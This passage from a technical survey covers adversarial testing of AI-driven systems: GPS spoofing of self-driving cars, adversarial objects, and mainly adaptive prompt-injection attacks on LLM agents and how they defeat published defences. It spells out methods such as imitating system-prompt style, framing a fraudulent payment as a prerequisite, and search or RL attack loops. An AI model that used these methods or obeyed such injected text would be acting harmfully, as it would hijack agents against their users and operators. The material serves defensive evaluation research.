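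$$x_{\text{new}}=x+\frac{P}{P+R}(z-x),$$

where $P$ is the variance of the estimate and $R$ that of the reading. The filter treats a reading as an outlier if $(z-x)^2/(P+R)$ exceeds 3.841.

When the estimate is more uncertain, a larger false reading can pass the outlier check, and the filter gives that reading more weight. For example, if the sensor noise variance $R$ is 0.04 square metres and the estimate's variance $P$ is 0.01, the largest false reading that passes is 0.44 metres off and moves the estimate by 0.09 metres. If $P$ is 0.12, a reading 0.78 metres off passes and moves the estimate by 0.59 metres.

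Shen and colleagues searched for the strongest possible ten-second attacks on a recorded drive. From 76% of starting points, even the best attack couldn't shift the position estimate by the 0.895 metres needed to leave a local road, so fusion did provide protection. In 14% of cases, however, the error grew exponentially past two metres, because the estimate had drifted so far towards the fake GPS position that the filter began to reject the correct lidar readings as outliers. They call this a *take-over*, and it happened when ordinary sensor noise had made the filter's position estimate uncertain. In simulated data without noise, no attack moved the estimate more than 0.076 metres, so tests that used only such data would have missed the vulnerability.

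The attacker can't see the filter's uncertainty, but can follow the car and watch how it moves. In Shen and colleagues' attack, he first sends GPS positions with a small constant error. When the car drifts enough to touch a lane line, he infers that the filter is vulnerable and increases the error exponentially. With the best settings for each of six recorded drives, the attack pushed the estimate off the road within two minutes from at least 97% of starting points, and into the oncoming lane from at least 91%. On the Apollo drive, random false positions succeeded only 3.7% and 0.2% of the time, respectively.

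The best settings differed for every drive, and a real attacker wouldn't know them in advance. Shen and colleagues estimated that an attacker could find good ones by practising on cars of the same model, for example by booking self-driving taxis. About 42 trips of a minute and a half each gave settings that sent the car off the road 84.2% of the time and into the oncoming lane 80.7% of the time. These are probably better estimates of the danger than the headline figures. Shen and colleagues tested the attack on recordings and in simulation, not on a real car.

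One countermeasure is for receivers to look for signals with unusual strength or direction, though more advanced transmitters can evade some of these checks. Cryptographic authentication would stop forgery but not the replay of genuine signals, and it requires changes to satellites and receivers. The most practical short-term option is to check the position against lane markings seen by a camera. But attackers can fool lane detection too, and a car that detects the attack still doesn't know where it is, so it might stop in the middle of a highway.

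#### One object for two sensors

An attacker can sometimes fool a camera and a lidar with the same object. Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, noted that stickers fool cameras but barely affect lidar, while an object's shape affects both. They adjusted the surface of a digital traffic cone by gradient descent, as in the earlier attacks on image classifiers, until neither sensor's detector recognised an obstacle. No point moved more than 2 centimetres along any axis, and the average straight-line movement was a little over 3 centimetres. This attacker knows the detection models in full and only has to leave the printed object on the road.

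Cao and colleagues inserted cones, benches and toy cars into 100 recorded road scenes and tested four pairs of detectors from two open-source driving systems. They counted an attack as successful only if both detectors missed the object, so no rule for combining the two results could have detected it. The attack succeeded at least 91% of the time for every combination of object and detector pair. Random dents of similar size in the cone succeeded 8% of the time, so the optimisation mattered far more than the amount of damage.

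The physical evidence is more limited. A lidar on a real car detected a full-size printed cube in 1 of 108 frames, compared with 84 of 99 for an ordinary box. The researchers tested both sensors together on a miniature road, where a small printed cone escaped detection at 18 of 20 positions. In a driving simulator, Apollo hit the altered cone in all 100 runs and a normal cone in none. The researchers didn't test systems that use a neural network to fuse the sensor data.

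Cao and colleagues' best countermeasure, smoothing the sensor input, cut the attack's success rate from 100% to 66% without making the car miss normal cones. Retraining one detector on altered objects cut it to 69% for the bench. Neither test used an attacker who adapted to the countermeasure, so both figures probably overstate the protection. They also suggest adding sensors at different positions, or radar. These might make it harder to find a shape that fools the system, but shape affects radar as well. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on vehicle perception, describes multi-sensor fusion as an emerging threat.

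### Estimating what an input costs

These cases suggest that an input is hard to influence when changing it would defeat the attacker's purpose, or when the attacker has to repeat the work for every attack. The JavaScript in a malicious PDF meets the first condition, provided the detector can read it. The traffic cone meets neither condition. Its designer runs the optimisation only once, and the same shape often works on other detectors, with an average success rate of about 75% for toy cars.

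For an attacker who wants money, the tester can write the cost of one attack as a share of the preparation plus whatever each attempt needs. If the preparation costs $F$ and serves $n$ attempts, each attempt costs a further $c$, and an attempt succeeds with probability $p$ and brings in $g$, the attack pays when

$$\frac{F}{n}+c<pg.$$

In the fraud example, the tester would first work out the target, an account risk just under 0.65. He would then list the ways to reach it, such as waiting, buying an old account or stealing one. He would find the price of each, if possible by trying it on accounts the company has set aside for the test. Suppose a fraudster spends \$600 on a script that keeps 300 accounts lightly active while they age, and \$1 on a phone number for each. If every account sends one message, and half the messages bring in \$40, an attempt costs \$3 and returns \$20 on average.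 The months of waiting hardly matter, because all accounts age at the same time.

Suppose the company also requires a verified bank account, which costs a fraudster \$30. If each account can support only one sender, an attempt costs \$33 and the fraud loses money. If the fraudster can reuse an account for thirty senders, it adds only \$1 to each attempt. The limit on reuse therefore protects the company more than the price of the account does.

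This calculation doesn't work for an attacker with other motives. Shen and colleagues consider a company that wants to discredit a rival's cars and an attacker who wants to murder a specific person. The tester should compare the total cost of the attack with what such attackers could afford. Shen and colleagues cite \$223 for a basic GPS transmitter and about the price of a laptop for a better one, but their attacker also needs a car that can track the victim precisely.

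An attack found by a tester puts an upper limit on how hard the system is to fool, since a real attacker may know an easier one, but a failed search doesn't set a lower limit. Someone who had tried only random GPS errors or random dents in a traffic cone would have concluded that fooling a sensor-fusion system was nearly impossible.

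## Building an attacker who knows the defence

Anyone can send the invoice assistant any email, but perhaps only a tiny share of possible emails would get a stranger paid. Random attempts would mostly fail, as they did against self-driving cars, so the tester needs to use failed attempts to guide later ones. Nasr and colleagues describe a four-step loop that most successful attacks on language models follow.

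### The attack loop

The attacker *proposes* some candidate texts, which for the invoice assistant would be email bodies. He *scores* each one by running the system on it and rating the result. He then *selects* the most promising, *updates* how he writes candidates, and starts again.

The attacker's search depends heavily on how each attempt is scored. Suppose the assistant ignores the first email, asks the user about the second, and tries to pay in response to the third but gets the account number wrong. All three emails failed, so a score that records only success would be the same for each, and the attacker would be searching at random. Nasr and colleagues therefore had a separate language model rate each result from 1 to 10. In their search attack, the model writing the candidates received both this rating and the target's output.

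A graded score can also mislead the search. In one test of StruQ, a defence that trains a model to ignore instructions in its data field, the attacker's goal was to make the model print a certain phrase. The attacking model learned to write the phrase repeatedly, because language models tend to continue a repetition. Its score rose, but the tester learned nothing about the defence from this. The tester should therefore use the graded score only to guide the search, and count successes with a stricter measure, such as AgentDojo's code checks. Nasr and colleagues also verified their attacks by hand.

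### Gradients, reinforcement learning and search

A gradient attack needs the model's weights. The attacker picks the output he wants, such as a payment to his own account, and defines a loss $L$ that falls as this output becomes more likely. The model represents each token as a list of numbers called an embedding. If the attacker replaces a token with embedding $e$ by one with embedding $e'$, the loss changes by roughly

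$$L(e')-L(e)\approx(e'-e)\cdot\nabla_e L.$$

This estimate is good for small changes, like those an attacker makes to the pixels of an image, but swapping one token for another is a large change. The attacker can therefore use the estimate only to shortlist replacements, and then has to run the model on each one to see which works best. GCG, the standard method, takes 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries, for a 20-token suffix. A tester who has the weights can process many of these queries together, and each needs only one pass through the model. If each query were instead a ten-second run of the whole invoice assistant, running them one after another would take almost 30 days.

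He, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *PIPETTE* that gradients also can't pass through an agent's tool calls. Nasr and colleagues consider current gradient attacks on language models unreliable. They tried a gradient attack on only one of the twelve defences they attacked, and they recommend methods that work directly on text.

In *reinforcement learning*, one language model writes attacks on another, and a training program adjusts the attacking model's weights to favour whatever scored well. Nasr and colleagues gave their attacking model five tries per session, with the response and the score after each try, and ran 32 sessions per case. Their update rule compares each reward $r_i$ with the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of its group:

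$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mu}{\sigma}.$$

Training makes attempts with a positive $A_i$ more likely and those with a negative $A_i$ less likely. If the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and one attempt in eight succeeds, $A_i$ is about 2.6 for the success and about −0.4 for each failure. If all eight fail, the rewards are equal and the model learns nothing, which is another reason to give near misses some credit. The training is expensive, but the attacking model can then apply what it learned to new tasks.

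*Search* changes the attacking model's input and leaves its weights fixed. Nasr and colleagues stored earlier attempts, showed the model some of them with their scores and the target's responses, and asked for eight new versions at a time. They grouped the stored attempts by length and diversity and kept the best in each group, so that the model would not see only one successful style. The search could make up to 800 queries per case. They also tried a simpler way of storing attempts and doubt that the choice matters much. Search is probably the best place for most testers to start, since it requires no training and no access beyond the system's outputs.

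### The human contest

People can run the same loop by writing a text, watching what the agent does and trying again. Nasr and colleagues held an online contest with over 500 participants, 40 challenges and \$20,000 in prizes. Each challenge combined a user task and an attacker's goal from AgentDojo, sometimes with a defence added. Participants typed the text that a tool would return to the agent, then watched the agent's reasoning and tool calls. A successful attack earned 5,000 points minus the number of tokens in it, and the shortest one on each challenge won \$200, which gave people a reason to continue after their first success.

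The participants collectively beat every challenge, without being told whether the agent had a defence. The search attack also ran on 29 of the same scenarios, and with 800 queries it succeeded in 69% of them. At least one participant succeeded in each of the 29.

This comparison favours the humans, because up to several hundred people worked independently on a scenario while the search ran only once, and its results varied considerably between runs. Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search. The contest therefore doesn't show that a typical human tester beats an automated one. However, people found successful attacks in about nine scenarios where the search found none, and a tester relying on the search alone would have called those scenarios safe. Nasr and colleagues advise designers of a defence to spend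 some time trying to break it by hand, since they often know best where it is weak.

### Two meanings of "adaptive"

Researchers use "adaptive" both for an attacker who knows the defence and for one who keeps adjusting the attack to the system's responses. He et al. call the first "defense-adaptive" and the second "iterative-adaptive". Tsingenopoulos, Rimmer and colleagues (2023) make a similar distinction for attacks on image classifiers in *The Adaptive Arms Race*. They compare an attack to a machine with control knobs. Someone who understands the defence must invent the right knobs, and then someone or something must tune them.

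The contest participants adjusted their attacks without knowing the defences, while an engineer might read about a defence and write a single attack for it without trying it out. A good test needs an attacker who knows the defence and also adjusts the attack based on results. MELON, one of the twelve defences, runs the agent a second time on a different task and looks for tool calls that occur in both runs. Search succeeded against it 76% of the time without this information and 95% of the time when the attacking model had a full description of the design. In 2023 Tsingenopoulos and colleagues wrote that nobody could yet automate inventing new knobs for an attack to adjust. Two years later, the model attacking MELON quickly produced the strategy of writing text that has different effects in the two runs.

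It is easy to give an automated attacker knowledge of the defence. In the reinforcement-learning experiments, Nasr and colleagues gave the attacking model the methods section of each defence's paper.

He and colleagues didn't tailor the attacks to their defence when they tested it. They trained models to check, before each action, whether the latest tool result contains an instruction and whether the planned action serves the user's request. Two search attacks hijacked the agent in 0% to 10% of cases, depending on the model and the attack. But both attacks used their standard prompts, which didn't mention the checks. An attacker who knew about the checks would try to make the injected action, such as a payment, look like part of the user's request, and might do better.

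### What the attacker may see

Nasr and colleagues distinguish three levels of access. With *white-box* access, the attacker has the model's weights and can compute gradients. At the second level, the attacker can only send inputs, and sees the output along with the model's probabilities. At the third, the attacker can still send inputs but sees only the output.

A tester can reasonably use more access than a real attacker would have, because anyone could send the resulting email. If it works, it disproves the claim that no email can make the assistant pay a stranger, however the tester found it. To test the weaker claim that outsiders are unlikely to find such an email, the tester should restrict the search to what an outsider sees.

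The tester must also decide whether the attacker sees the defence's signals. When Nasr and colleagues attacked detectors, they gave the attacking model the detector's confidence score for each text and whether it had been flagged. A stranger who emails the invoice assistant might get no reply. But if the company uses a public detector, he can run a copy himself and see the score.

Evidence from image classifiers suggests that a designer can't rely on hiding these signals, though hiding them may make an attack harder. The Blacklight defence stores past queries and rejects new ones that are too similar to them, since an attacker who is refining an image sends many near-copies of it. An attack called OARS used the rejections to work out which changes would go undetected. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues then bypassed Blacklight without any rejection signal. The tester can run the attack both with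 and without the signal and report the difference.

Some attackers can react while the agent is working. In *CoER* (2026), the attacker can write in several places that the agent comes across in one run, and sees the agent's visible steps so far before writing each text. This would fit an attacker who runs a website that the agent visits page by page, but not one who sends a single email and has to write everything in advance.

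### How large a budget is fair

Nasr and colleagues assume an attacker with plenty of computing power, because they want to know whether a defence works at all, not how much effort it takes to break. They count a defence as secure if breaking it would take more computation than anyone has, as with encryption, but not if a cluster of GPUs can break it in a day.

If the company's invoice assistant is a commercial product, an attacker can practise on his own copy and send the company only the email that worked. Some designers will object that sending the assistant 800 fraudulent emails would attract attention. It would, but the attacker only has to send them all to the company if he can't obtain a similar system. The objection is stronger in that case, because the company could see every attempt.

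*AutoPI* gives its attacker many attempts, the user's current task and a transcript of each failure. The paper calls this setup deliberately permissive and says its results don't estimate the risk from real attackers, who would rarely know so much. A permissive test can still find weaknesses in defences that already stop most fixed attacks.

Testers comparing two attack methods should give them equal computing time rather than equal numbers of attempts. With training included, each attempt by *AutoPI*'s attacker takes 0.6 GPU-seconds, while an attempt by the three rival methods takes between 2.9 and 14.5. Ten minutes on one GPU would therefore allow 1,000 attempts with the fastest method but only about 41 with the slowest.

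Allowing many attempts per task also limits how many tasks a tester can run. He et al. gave each of their two searches about 250 attempts per task. Running both searches on all 420 of their AgentDojo cases would have taken up to 209,160 agent runs for each combination of defence and model, so they used 40 cases.

### How an attack can be weak without anyone noticing

A failed attack looks the same in the results whether the defence stopped it or the attack was no good. For example, a language model with safety training often refuses to write injections. If a tester mistakes these refusals for failed attacks, the defence looks stronger than it is. He and colleagues used attacking models modified not to refuse, and Nasr and colleagues used a model without safety training for their reinforcement learning.

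Some of the attacker's goals may also be impossible. One detector that Nasr and colleagues tested deleted the secret the attacker wanted because it misclassified the secret as an attack. No injection could then send the secret out, so the researchers excluded those goals from that detector's results.

An attack that succeeds often can still be weak if it always uses the same trick. He et al. found this problem while studying how developers train models on attacks. They ran two automated attackers, RL-Hammer and PISmith, against Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on 560 tasks. PISmith succeeded at least once on 68.75% of the tasks and produced 7,132 successful attacks. RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39% and produced 4,282. The researchers retrained one copy of the model on each collection, then tested both copies on 40 other tasks with three attacks that neither had seen. The strongest of these hijacked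 the copy trained on PISmith's attacks 47.5% of the time and the copy trained on RL-Hammer's 27.5% of the time.

They repeated the comparison with a second model, Llama-8B, and with a second training method, in which the model learns to copy the actions it would have taken without the attack. They also built their own attacker, which earns an extra reward for using a technique that isn't yet in its collection. The table shows how many of the 40 tasks the strongest attack hijacked after training on each collection.

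| Model and training | RL-Hammer's attacks | PISmith's attacks | He and colleagues' attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 | 19 | 8 |
| Llama-8B, reinforcement learning | 10 | 11 | 4 |
| Llama-8B, copying | 6 | 8 | 2 |
| Qwen3-4B, copying | 6 | 5 | 1 |

PISmith's collection was larger for both models but led to a worse result in three of the four rows. This evidence is thin, because only the first row shows a large difference between the two published attackers, and the others differ by one or two tasks. Even for that row's 19 against 11, a 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −1 to 41 percentage points, treating the results as independent samples. In addition, He and colleagues chose these 40 tasks because fixed attacks had already succeeded on them against the original Qwen3-4B, so the rates don't apply to ordinary tasks.

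The attacker that He and colleagues built had the largest collection, with 8,299 attacks on Qwen3-4B, and gave the best results, so collecting more attacks does not necessarily make a defence worse. The experiment suggests that the number of successful attacks is a poor guide to how much a model can learn from them.

The likely reason is repetition. RL-Hammer and PISmith are both designed to encourage variety, but they measure it by wording or by how predictable the text is. RL-Hammer's designers reported that their attacker satisfied the measure by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text while reusing the same technique. To compare techniques instead of wording, He et al. had a language model describe how each successful attack worked and reduced the descriptions to a short list of techniques. Another model then rated, from 0 to 1, how well the list explained attacks from a separate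 set. On Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer's rating levelled off near 0.2, and PISmith's stopped rising early in training. The attacker built by He et al. reached about 0.6. They haven't checked these ratings against human judgement, and they don't claim that repetition is the only cause.

*AutoPI* cites other evidence of the same problem. In one experiment, after developers added attacks based mostly on two templates to a model's training, the success rate of an unfamiliar family of attacks rose from 25.7% to 30.7%. OpenAI's automated attacker, GPT-Red, also settled on a narrow set of strategies when trained against a single defender.

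### Checking that the attack is strong enough

Before trusting a low attack success rate, the tester should run the same attack on the system without its defence. Nasr and colleagues' search succeeded in every case on undefended Gemini 2.5 Pro, typically within about 13 queries, but in only 75% of cases on undefended GPT-5 Mini. A low rate on a defended GPT-5 Mini may therefore be partly due to the model or the limits of the search.

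The results for He and colleagues' defence show why this matters. Their two search attacks are a tree search called TAP and a genetic search, and the table shows how many of 40 tasks each one hijacked.

| Model | TAP, undefended | TAP, defended | Genetic search, undefended | Genetic search, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B | 3 | 0 | 7 | 1 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 16 | 1 | 28 | 2 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 20 | 2 | 37 | 4 |

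Llama-8B has the best score with the defence but provides the weakest evidence for it, because the searches rarely succeeded on that model even without the defence. The strongest evidence comes from GPT-OSS-20B, despite its having the worst score. The searches may also have missed easy attacks on Llama-8B. A fixed attack that imitates chat formatting hijacked the undefended model in 30% of 420 cases, while the better search succeeded in 7 of 40 (17.5%). The comparison is rough because the two sets of tasks differ, but an adaptive attack should not do worse than a fixed one. Testers can reduce the risk of missing easy attacks by including known attacks among the search's starting texts.

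The attack should also improve with a larger budget. The tester can plot the success rate against the number of queries and see whether it is still rising at the end. If it is, the test stopped too early. A flat curve is harder to interpret, because the search may have found every attack there is or may be stuck. Most of Nasr and colleagues' searches levelled off after 100 to 200 queries, yet humans succeeded in every scenario where the search had failed. The tester can also start fresh runs from different texts, and if these break new cases, the first run was stuck. Another option is to try a more capable attacking model. The one used by He and colleagues had only 4 billion parameters, and they acknowledge that a larger budget might produce more successes.

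Finally, the tester should count how many different techniques the attack has used successfully. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, a news report on the PIPETTE experiment, suggests that customers ask vendors for this number as well as the number of successful attacks. *AutoPI* counts techniques using a published classification of 132 ways to construct an injection, grouped into 34 techniques. Its attacker writes at least one injection for each of the 132, then reworks those that fail. Against one open model, it succeeded with more than 90% of the techniques, while none of the rival attackers exceeded 65%. Because *AutoPI* used the same classification to write and count its attacks, the paper also compares attackers by text similarity, which doesn't depend on the classification.

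A search that succeeds more often can still find fewer vulnerabilities. In an experiment described in *AutoPI*, a search that only refined what had already worked succeeded 45.5% of the time and found 24 distinct vulnerabilities, while one that only explored succeeded 40% of the time but found 81. To catch weaknesses that either kind of search misses, the tester can run a separate search limited to each group of techniques. In results from Google that *AutoPI* cites, Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood a general adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios, but only 36% when the attacker had to use fake conversation turns. The general attacker could have used the same technique but evidently underused it.

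Even a complete sweep of this classification would miss data injection, because it covers only ways to construct an instruction.

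## Testing separation enforced inside the model

A defence inside the model has to show the model which text is trusted and get it to act on that distinction. The first part is fairly easy for the invoice assistant, because the surrounding program knows which text came from the user and which came from an email. Most successful attacks target the second part.

### How each method marks the boundary

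The simplest methods change only the prompt. In *spotlighting*, as Nasr and colleagues describe it, the program puts special delimiters around the trusted text and tells the model to pay extra attention to it. *Prompt sandwiching* repeats the user's request after the untrusted text to keep the model on task.

Developers can also train the model to follow an *instruction hierarchy*, which ranks messages by role, with the system prompt first, then the user, then tool results. Gros and Gleave (2026) point out in *Evaluating using Mock Tool Calls to Quarantine Untrusted Prompt Inputs* that OpenAI's published specification gives tool messages "no authority".

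StruQ puts untrusted data in a separate message field. Reserved tokens mark where each field begins, and the program keeps them out of the data so that an attacker can't write them. Developers then fine-tune the model on examples with simulated injections, in which the correct output is always the answer to the user's request.

SecAlign adds a wrong answer to each example. For an input $x$ with a simulated injection, let $y^+$ be the answer to the user's request and $y^-$ the answer to the injected one. Training minimises

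$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_0(y^+\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_0(y^-\mid x)}\right]\right),$$

where $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training gives to answer $y$, $\pi_0$ is the same for the original model, $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\beta$ is a constant. The loss falls when $y^+$ becomes more likely and $y^-$ less likely, compared with the original model. This method is called direct preference optimisation, or DPO. The improved version, Meta SecAlign, varies where the simulated injection appears and uses the model's own answers as examples, as Gong, Liu and Wang (2026) explain in *LOCALALIGN*.

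In *LTBD*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) add four new delimiter tokens, which mark the beginning and end of the instruction and of the data, and train only the embeddings of these tokens. On one benchmark, fixed attacks against Llama-3.1-8B succeeded 23.08% of the time when all four tokens were at the start of the prompt, but only 0.48% of the time when they were at the boundaries.

Two other methods change how the model processes every untrusted token. ASIDE rotates the token's embedding by 90 degrees, so the same word looks different to the model in an email than in a user's request. In *Heads of Security*, Shilov, Yang and colleagues (2026) change attention, the step that sets how much each earlier token contributes to the next one. A model has many attention heads, each of which weights the earlier tokens differently. If a head would put a share $w$ of its attention on untrusted text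 and the rest on trusted text, a gate $s$ between 0 and 1 on the untrusted text changes that share to

$$\frac{sw}{sw+(1-w)}.$$

With $w=0.5$ and $s=0.1$, the untrusted share falls from 50% to about 9%. Training sets the gates separately for each head, so a head that helps the model follow instructions can give the email little weight while another still reads the invoice amount. For Llama-3.3-70B, this requires training 46,080 parameters, compared with 349 million for Meta SecAlign.

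Zverev and colleagues built a benchmark called SEP to measure how well a model separates instructions from data. Each example has a trusted instruction, some data, and an extra instruction hidden in the data. The extra instruction comes with a *witness* word, which should appear in the answer only if the model followed it. For witnesses $w_i$ and answers $y_i$, the share of examples in which separation failed is

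$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[w_i\text{ appears in }y_i].$$

String matching makes this measure unreliable because it finds "cat" in "indicate". In *SecPO*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) read 1,024 answers by hand and found that string matching had wrongly counted 67 of them as successful attacks. They count an attack as successful only if nine calls to language-model judges all confirm it, a rule that made no mistakes on the same answers. A failure on SEP shows that the model obeyed the wrong text, but not that it would have made a payment if an attacker had asked for one, because the extra instruction may be as harmless as a request to add a sentence about the seasons.

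### The defences that failed in 2025

AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against spotlighting and sandwiching, and the reported attack success rate against Meta SecAlign was 2%. The search attack of Nasr and colleagues raised all three rates above 95%. The table gives their results for the ten of their twelve tested defences that target prompt injection.

| Defence | How it works | Attack | Success |
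|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Delimiters and a prompt | Search | Above 95% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request | Search | Above 95% |
| StruQ | Separate fields and fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning | Every case tried |
| Meta SecAlign | Separate fields and preference training | Search | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | A second model flags injections | Search | Above 90% |
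| PIGuard | A second model flags injections | Search | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | A test task with a secret key | Reinforcement learning | Every case tried |
| MELON | A second run with a different task | Search | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

The other two defences, RPO and Circuit Breakers, are meant to stop jailbreaks, in which the user is the attacker. Reinforcement learning attacks succeeded 98% of the time against RPO and 100% of the time against Circuit Breakers.

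These rates can't be used to rank the defences, because Nasr and colleagues mostly tested each one on the benchmark its designers had used. In the StruQ test, for example, the attacker only had to make the model print a set phrase, which is probably easier than getting an agent to make a payment. The contest participants also often beat the prompting defences, with 265 successful attacks on spotlighting and 178 on sandwiching. Nasr and colleagues saw no measurable difference between the kinds of attack that worked with and without a prompting defence.

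The four detectors are separate models that check text before or after the main model handles it. Many of the texts that got past them looked like ordinary office notes, such as a reminder that company policy requires staff to delete a temporary file after rescheduling a meeting. A detector that flagged such notes would also flag a lot of genuine mail. Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attackers.

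Shilov and colleagues tested instruction-hierarchy training, which was not among the twelve defences, by attacking GPT-OSS-20B, an open model that OpenAI trained this way. The fixed attacks in the InjecAgent benchmark never succeeded, but RL-Hammer, the automated attacker that learns by reinforcement, succeeded 97% of the time on the same benchmark.

### Imitated roles and invented prerequisites

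Two tricks account for many of these failures. The first is to make the untrusted text imitate a higher-ranked role. Most of the attacks that reinforcement learning found against the fine-tuned defences sounded like a system prompt. StruQ's program had kept the real role markers out of the data, so the model received this text in the correct field, but it still followed the text's instructions, apparently because it identified a text's role partly by its style.

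An attacker can also imitate the markers with tokens whose embeddings are close to those of the real markers, which the program doesn't remove because they are different tokens. In *SecOPD*, Peng, Lian and colleagues (2026) tried this on Qwen3.6-27B with Meta SecAlign and succeeded in only 5.5% of SEP examples. PISmith, which like RL-Hammer trains an attacking model against its target, succeeded in 94.0%. A tester who tries only forged delimiters can therefore badly overestimate a defence.

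Measurements inside the model also support this explanation. Ye and colleagues trained probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict a token's role from the model's internal activations. The more strongly the probe classified an injected passage as user text, the more often the attack succeeded. Shilov and colleagues applied the same probes to GPT-OSS-20B and found that the model often failed to recognise tool results as tool results, even in tasks without an attack. Their attention gates greatly improved the model's recognition of tool results and made injected text look less like the user's.

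The second trick presents the attacker's step as a prerequisite of the user's task. It suits an attack on prompt sandwiching, which works by keeping the model focused on the user's request. In one successful attack, the attacker described inviting an outsider to the company's Slack workspace as a security check that had to come first. An attacker could similarly tell the invoice assistant by email that the supplier's bank requires a small test transfer before it accepts the main payment. Repeating the request to pay the invoice wouldn't help, because the model would treat the transfer as part of paying it.

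An instruction hierarchy has the same weakness, because it settles conflicts between instructions and here there appears to be none. The designer can't forbid extra steps either, since some tasks have real prerequisites that the agent learns about from a web page or an email. Chen and colleagues say a defence could aim to ignore injected content, treat it purely as data, or follow it only when it is consistent with the user's request. They consider the third goal an open problem, because a step can be relevant to the task even if the user hasn't authorised it.

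Gong and colleagues suggest that the training didn't prevent such attacks partly because the simulated injections used to train Meta SecAlign were often far removed from the user's task. In their example, the user asks whether a forecast is sunny, and the correct answer is "True", while the injection asks for a multiplication whose answer is "98". A model can learn to reject "98" without learning to reject a wrong answer that fits the task. They found that a Meta SecAlign model was more likely to give the attacker's answer when it was closer to the correct one, but the correlation was only −0.22, so closeness explains about 5% of the variation.

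Nasr and colleagues compare this training to early adversarial training for image classifiers, which used weak or precomputed attacks and failed against new ones. Adversarial training became effective only when developers searched for new attacks against the current model at each training step.

### Why hiding an input did not help

Data Sentinel and MELON each rely on something the attacker supposedly doesn't know. Data Sentinel asks a model to repeat a secret key and ignore the text that follows. If the model repeats the key, Data Sentinel treats the text as safe. MELON runs the model twice, the second time with a hidden task, which is to summarise the tool results. A tool call that occurs in both runs probably came from those results and not from the user.

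Both defences test the attacker's text $u$ on a hidden task $h$ and draw a conclusion about the user's task $q$. The attacker therefore needs a text that changes what the model does on $q$ but has no visible effect on $h$. The secret key stops him from supplying the answer to $h$ himself, but he doesn't need to, because the model answers $h$ correctly unless his text interferes.

Nasr and colleagues' attacker had to get past Data Sentinel's detector and also switch the main model from one classification task to another. One successful text redefined a request to judge a message's sentiment as a request to detect spam, with sentiment as one of the clues. This presumably allowed the detector to still repeat its key. The attacks bypassed the defence in every case, and the model did the attacker's tasks with over 80% accuracy, about as well as an undefended model.

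The search reached a 76% success rate against MELON without knowing its design. Nasr and colleagues attribute this to chance, since some texts happened to trigger the malicious call only in the real run. The search could then keep those texts, because the ones that triggered the call in both runs failed. When given a description of MELON, the attacking model wrote texts that told the agent to ignore the extra step if it was only summarising. The contest participants found another 69 successful attacks.

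Choosing the hidden task at random for each email would defeat a text that names the hidden task, but the attacker can name the user's task instead. Anyone who sends an invoice can guess that the assistant will be paying invoices when it reads the invoice. Keeping the hidden task secret doesn't protect the assistant the way a password would, because the attacker doesn't have to reproduce it.

### The replies of 2026

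Researchers have since proposed several new defences and reported much lower attack success rates. The defences' designers ran all the tests in this table. That includes the second test of SecOPD, since three of its four designers also worked on SecPO.

| Defence | Attack | Success without the defence | Success with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mock tool calls | Search for a text that fools a grader, GPT-5.4 with a warning | 2% | 63% |
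| Learned delimiters | Five fixed templates with forged delimiters | 55% to 94%, with other templates | 0% to 0.48% |
| LocalAlign | Fixed templates with imitated delimiters, HotpotQA | 78% | 23% |
| LocalAlign | GCG with imitated delimiters, AlpacaFarm | 92.31% | 0.48% |
| Heads of Security | RL-Hammer, GPT-OSS-20B | 97% | 10% |
| SecOPD | PISmith, 10 attempts per SEP example | 97.9% | 9.0% |
| SecOPD | Genetic search, 800 attempts per SEP example | 100% | 86.7% |
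| SecPO | Genetic search, 800 attempts per SEP example | 100% | 13.3% |
| SecPO | Genetic search, 800 attempts per AgentDojo case | 81.3% | 8.8% |

#### Mock tool calls

Gros and Gleave wanted to protect models that grade other models' answers. If tool results have the least authority, a developer could fake a tool call and put the untrusted answer in its result. They tested this defence on seven models and three grading tasks. For each combination of model and task, they ran 18 automated searches for attack text, each with seven rounds, using three different attacking models. They then tried the best text from each search on 60 new questions.

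The container clearly raised the attack success rate in 29 of 60 comparisons, although the researchers had expected it to help the defence. It lowered the rate in one comparison, and the result was unclear in the other 30. When Claude Haiku 4.5 graded maths answers, the container raised attack success from 57% to 91%. A written warning not to trust the answer cut attack success against GPT-5.4 to 2%, but the rate was 63% with both the warning and the container.

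Successful texts often claimed that a system had already verified the answer. Gros and Gleave suspect that models believe such claims more readily in a tool result, because tools are usually a reliable source of facts during training. Tool results may therefore be highly credible even though they have little authority to give orders. The searches were short and had to find one text that worked on every question, so the rates are better for comparing prompt formats than for judging how safe any of them is.

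#### Learned delimiters and LocalAlign

Zhao and colleagues call their test adaptive because the attacker knows the four delimiters and where they go. The attack consists of five fixed templates that forge these delimiters in different arrangements, and the researchers had also used all five in training. They did not run a search to adjust the texts to the model's responses. In another test, ordinary fixed attacks from the CyberSecEval2 benchmark succeeded 12.73% of the time on Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 0.48% on AlpacaFarm for the attack they call adaptive. The benchmarks differ, but the low figure is weak evidence that the model would resist an attacker who writes a plausible prerequisite and uses no delimiters.

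LocalAlign addresses the problem of training targets that are far from the correct answer. Gong and colleagues use a language model to write injections whose answers are wrong but close to the correct one, such as "False" instead of "True", and give the closest examples more weight during training. They chose this approach because running GCG, the gradient attack, during training would have taken about 32,000 GPU-hours instead of 5.

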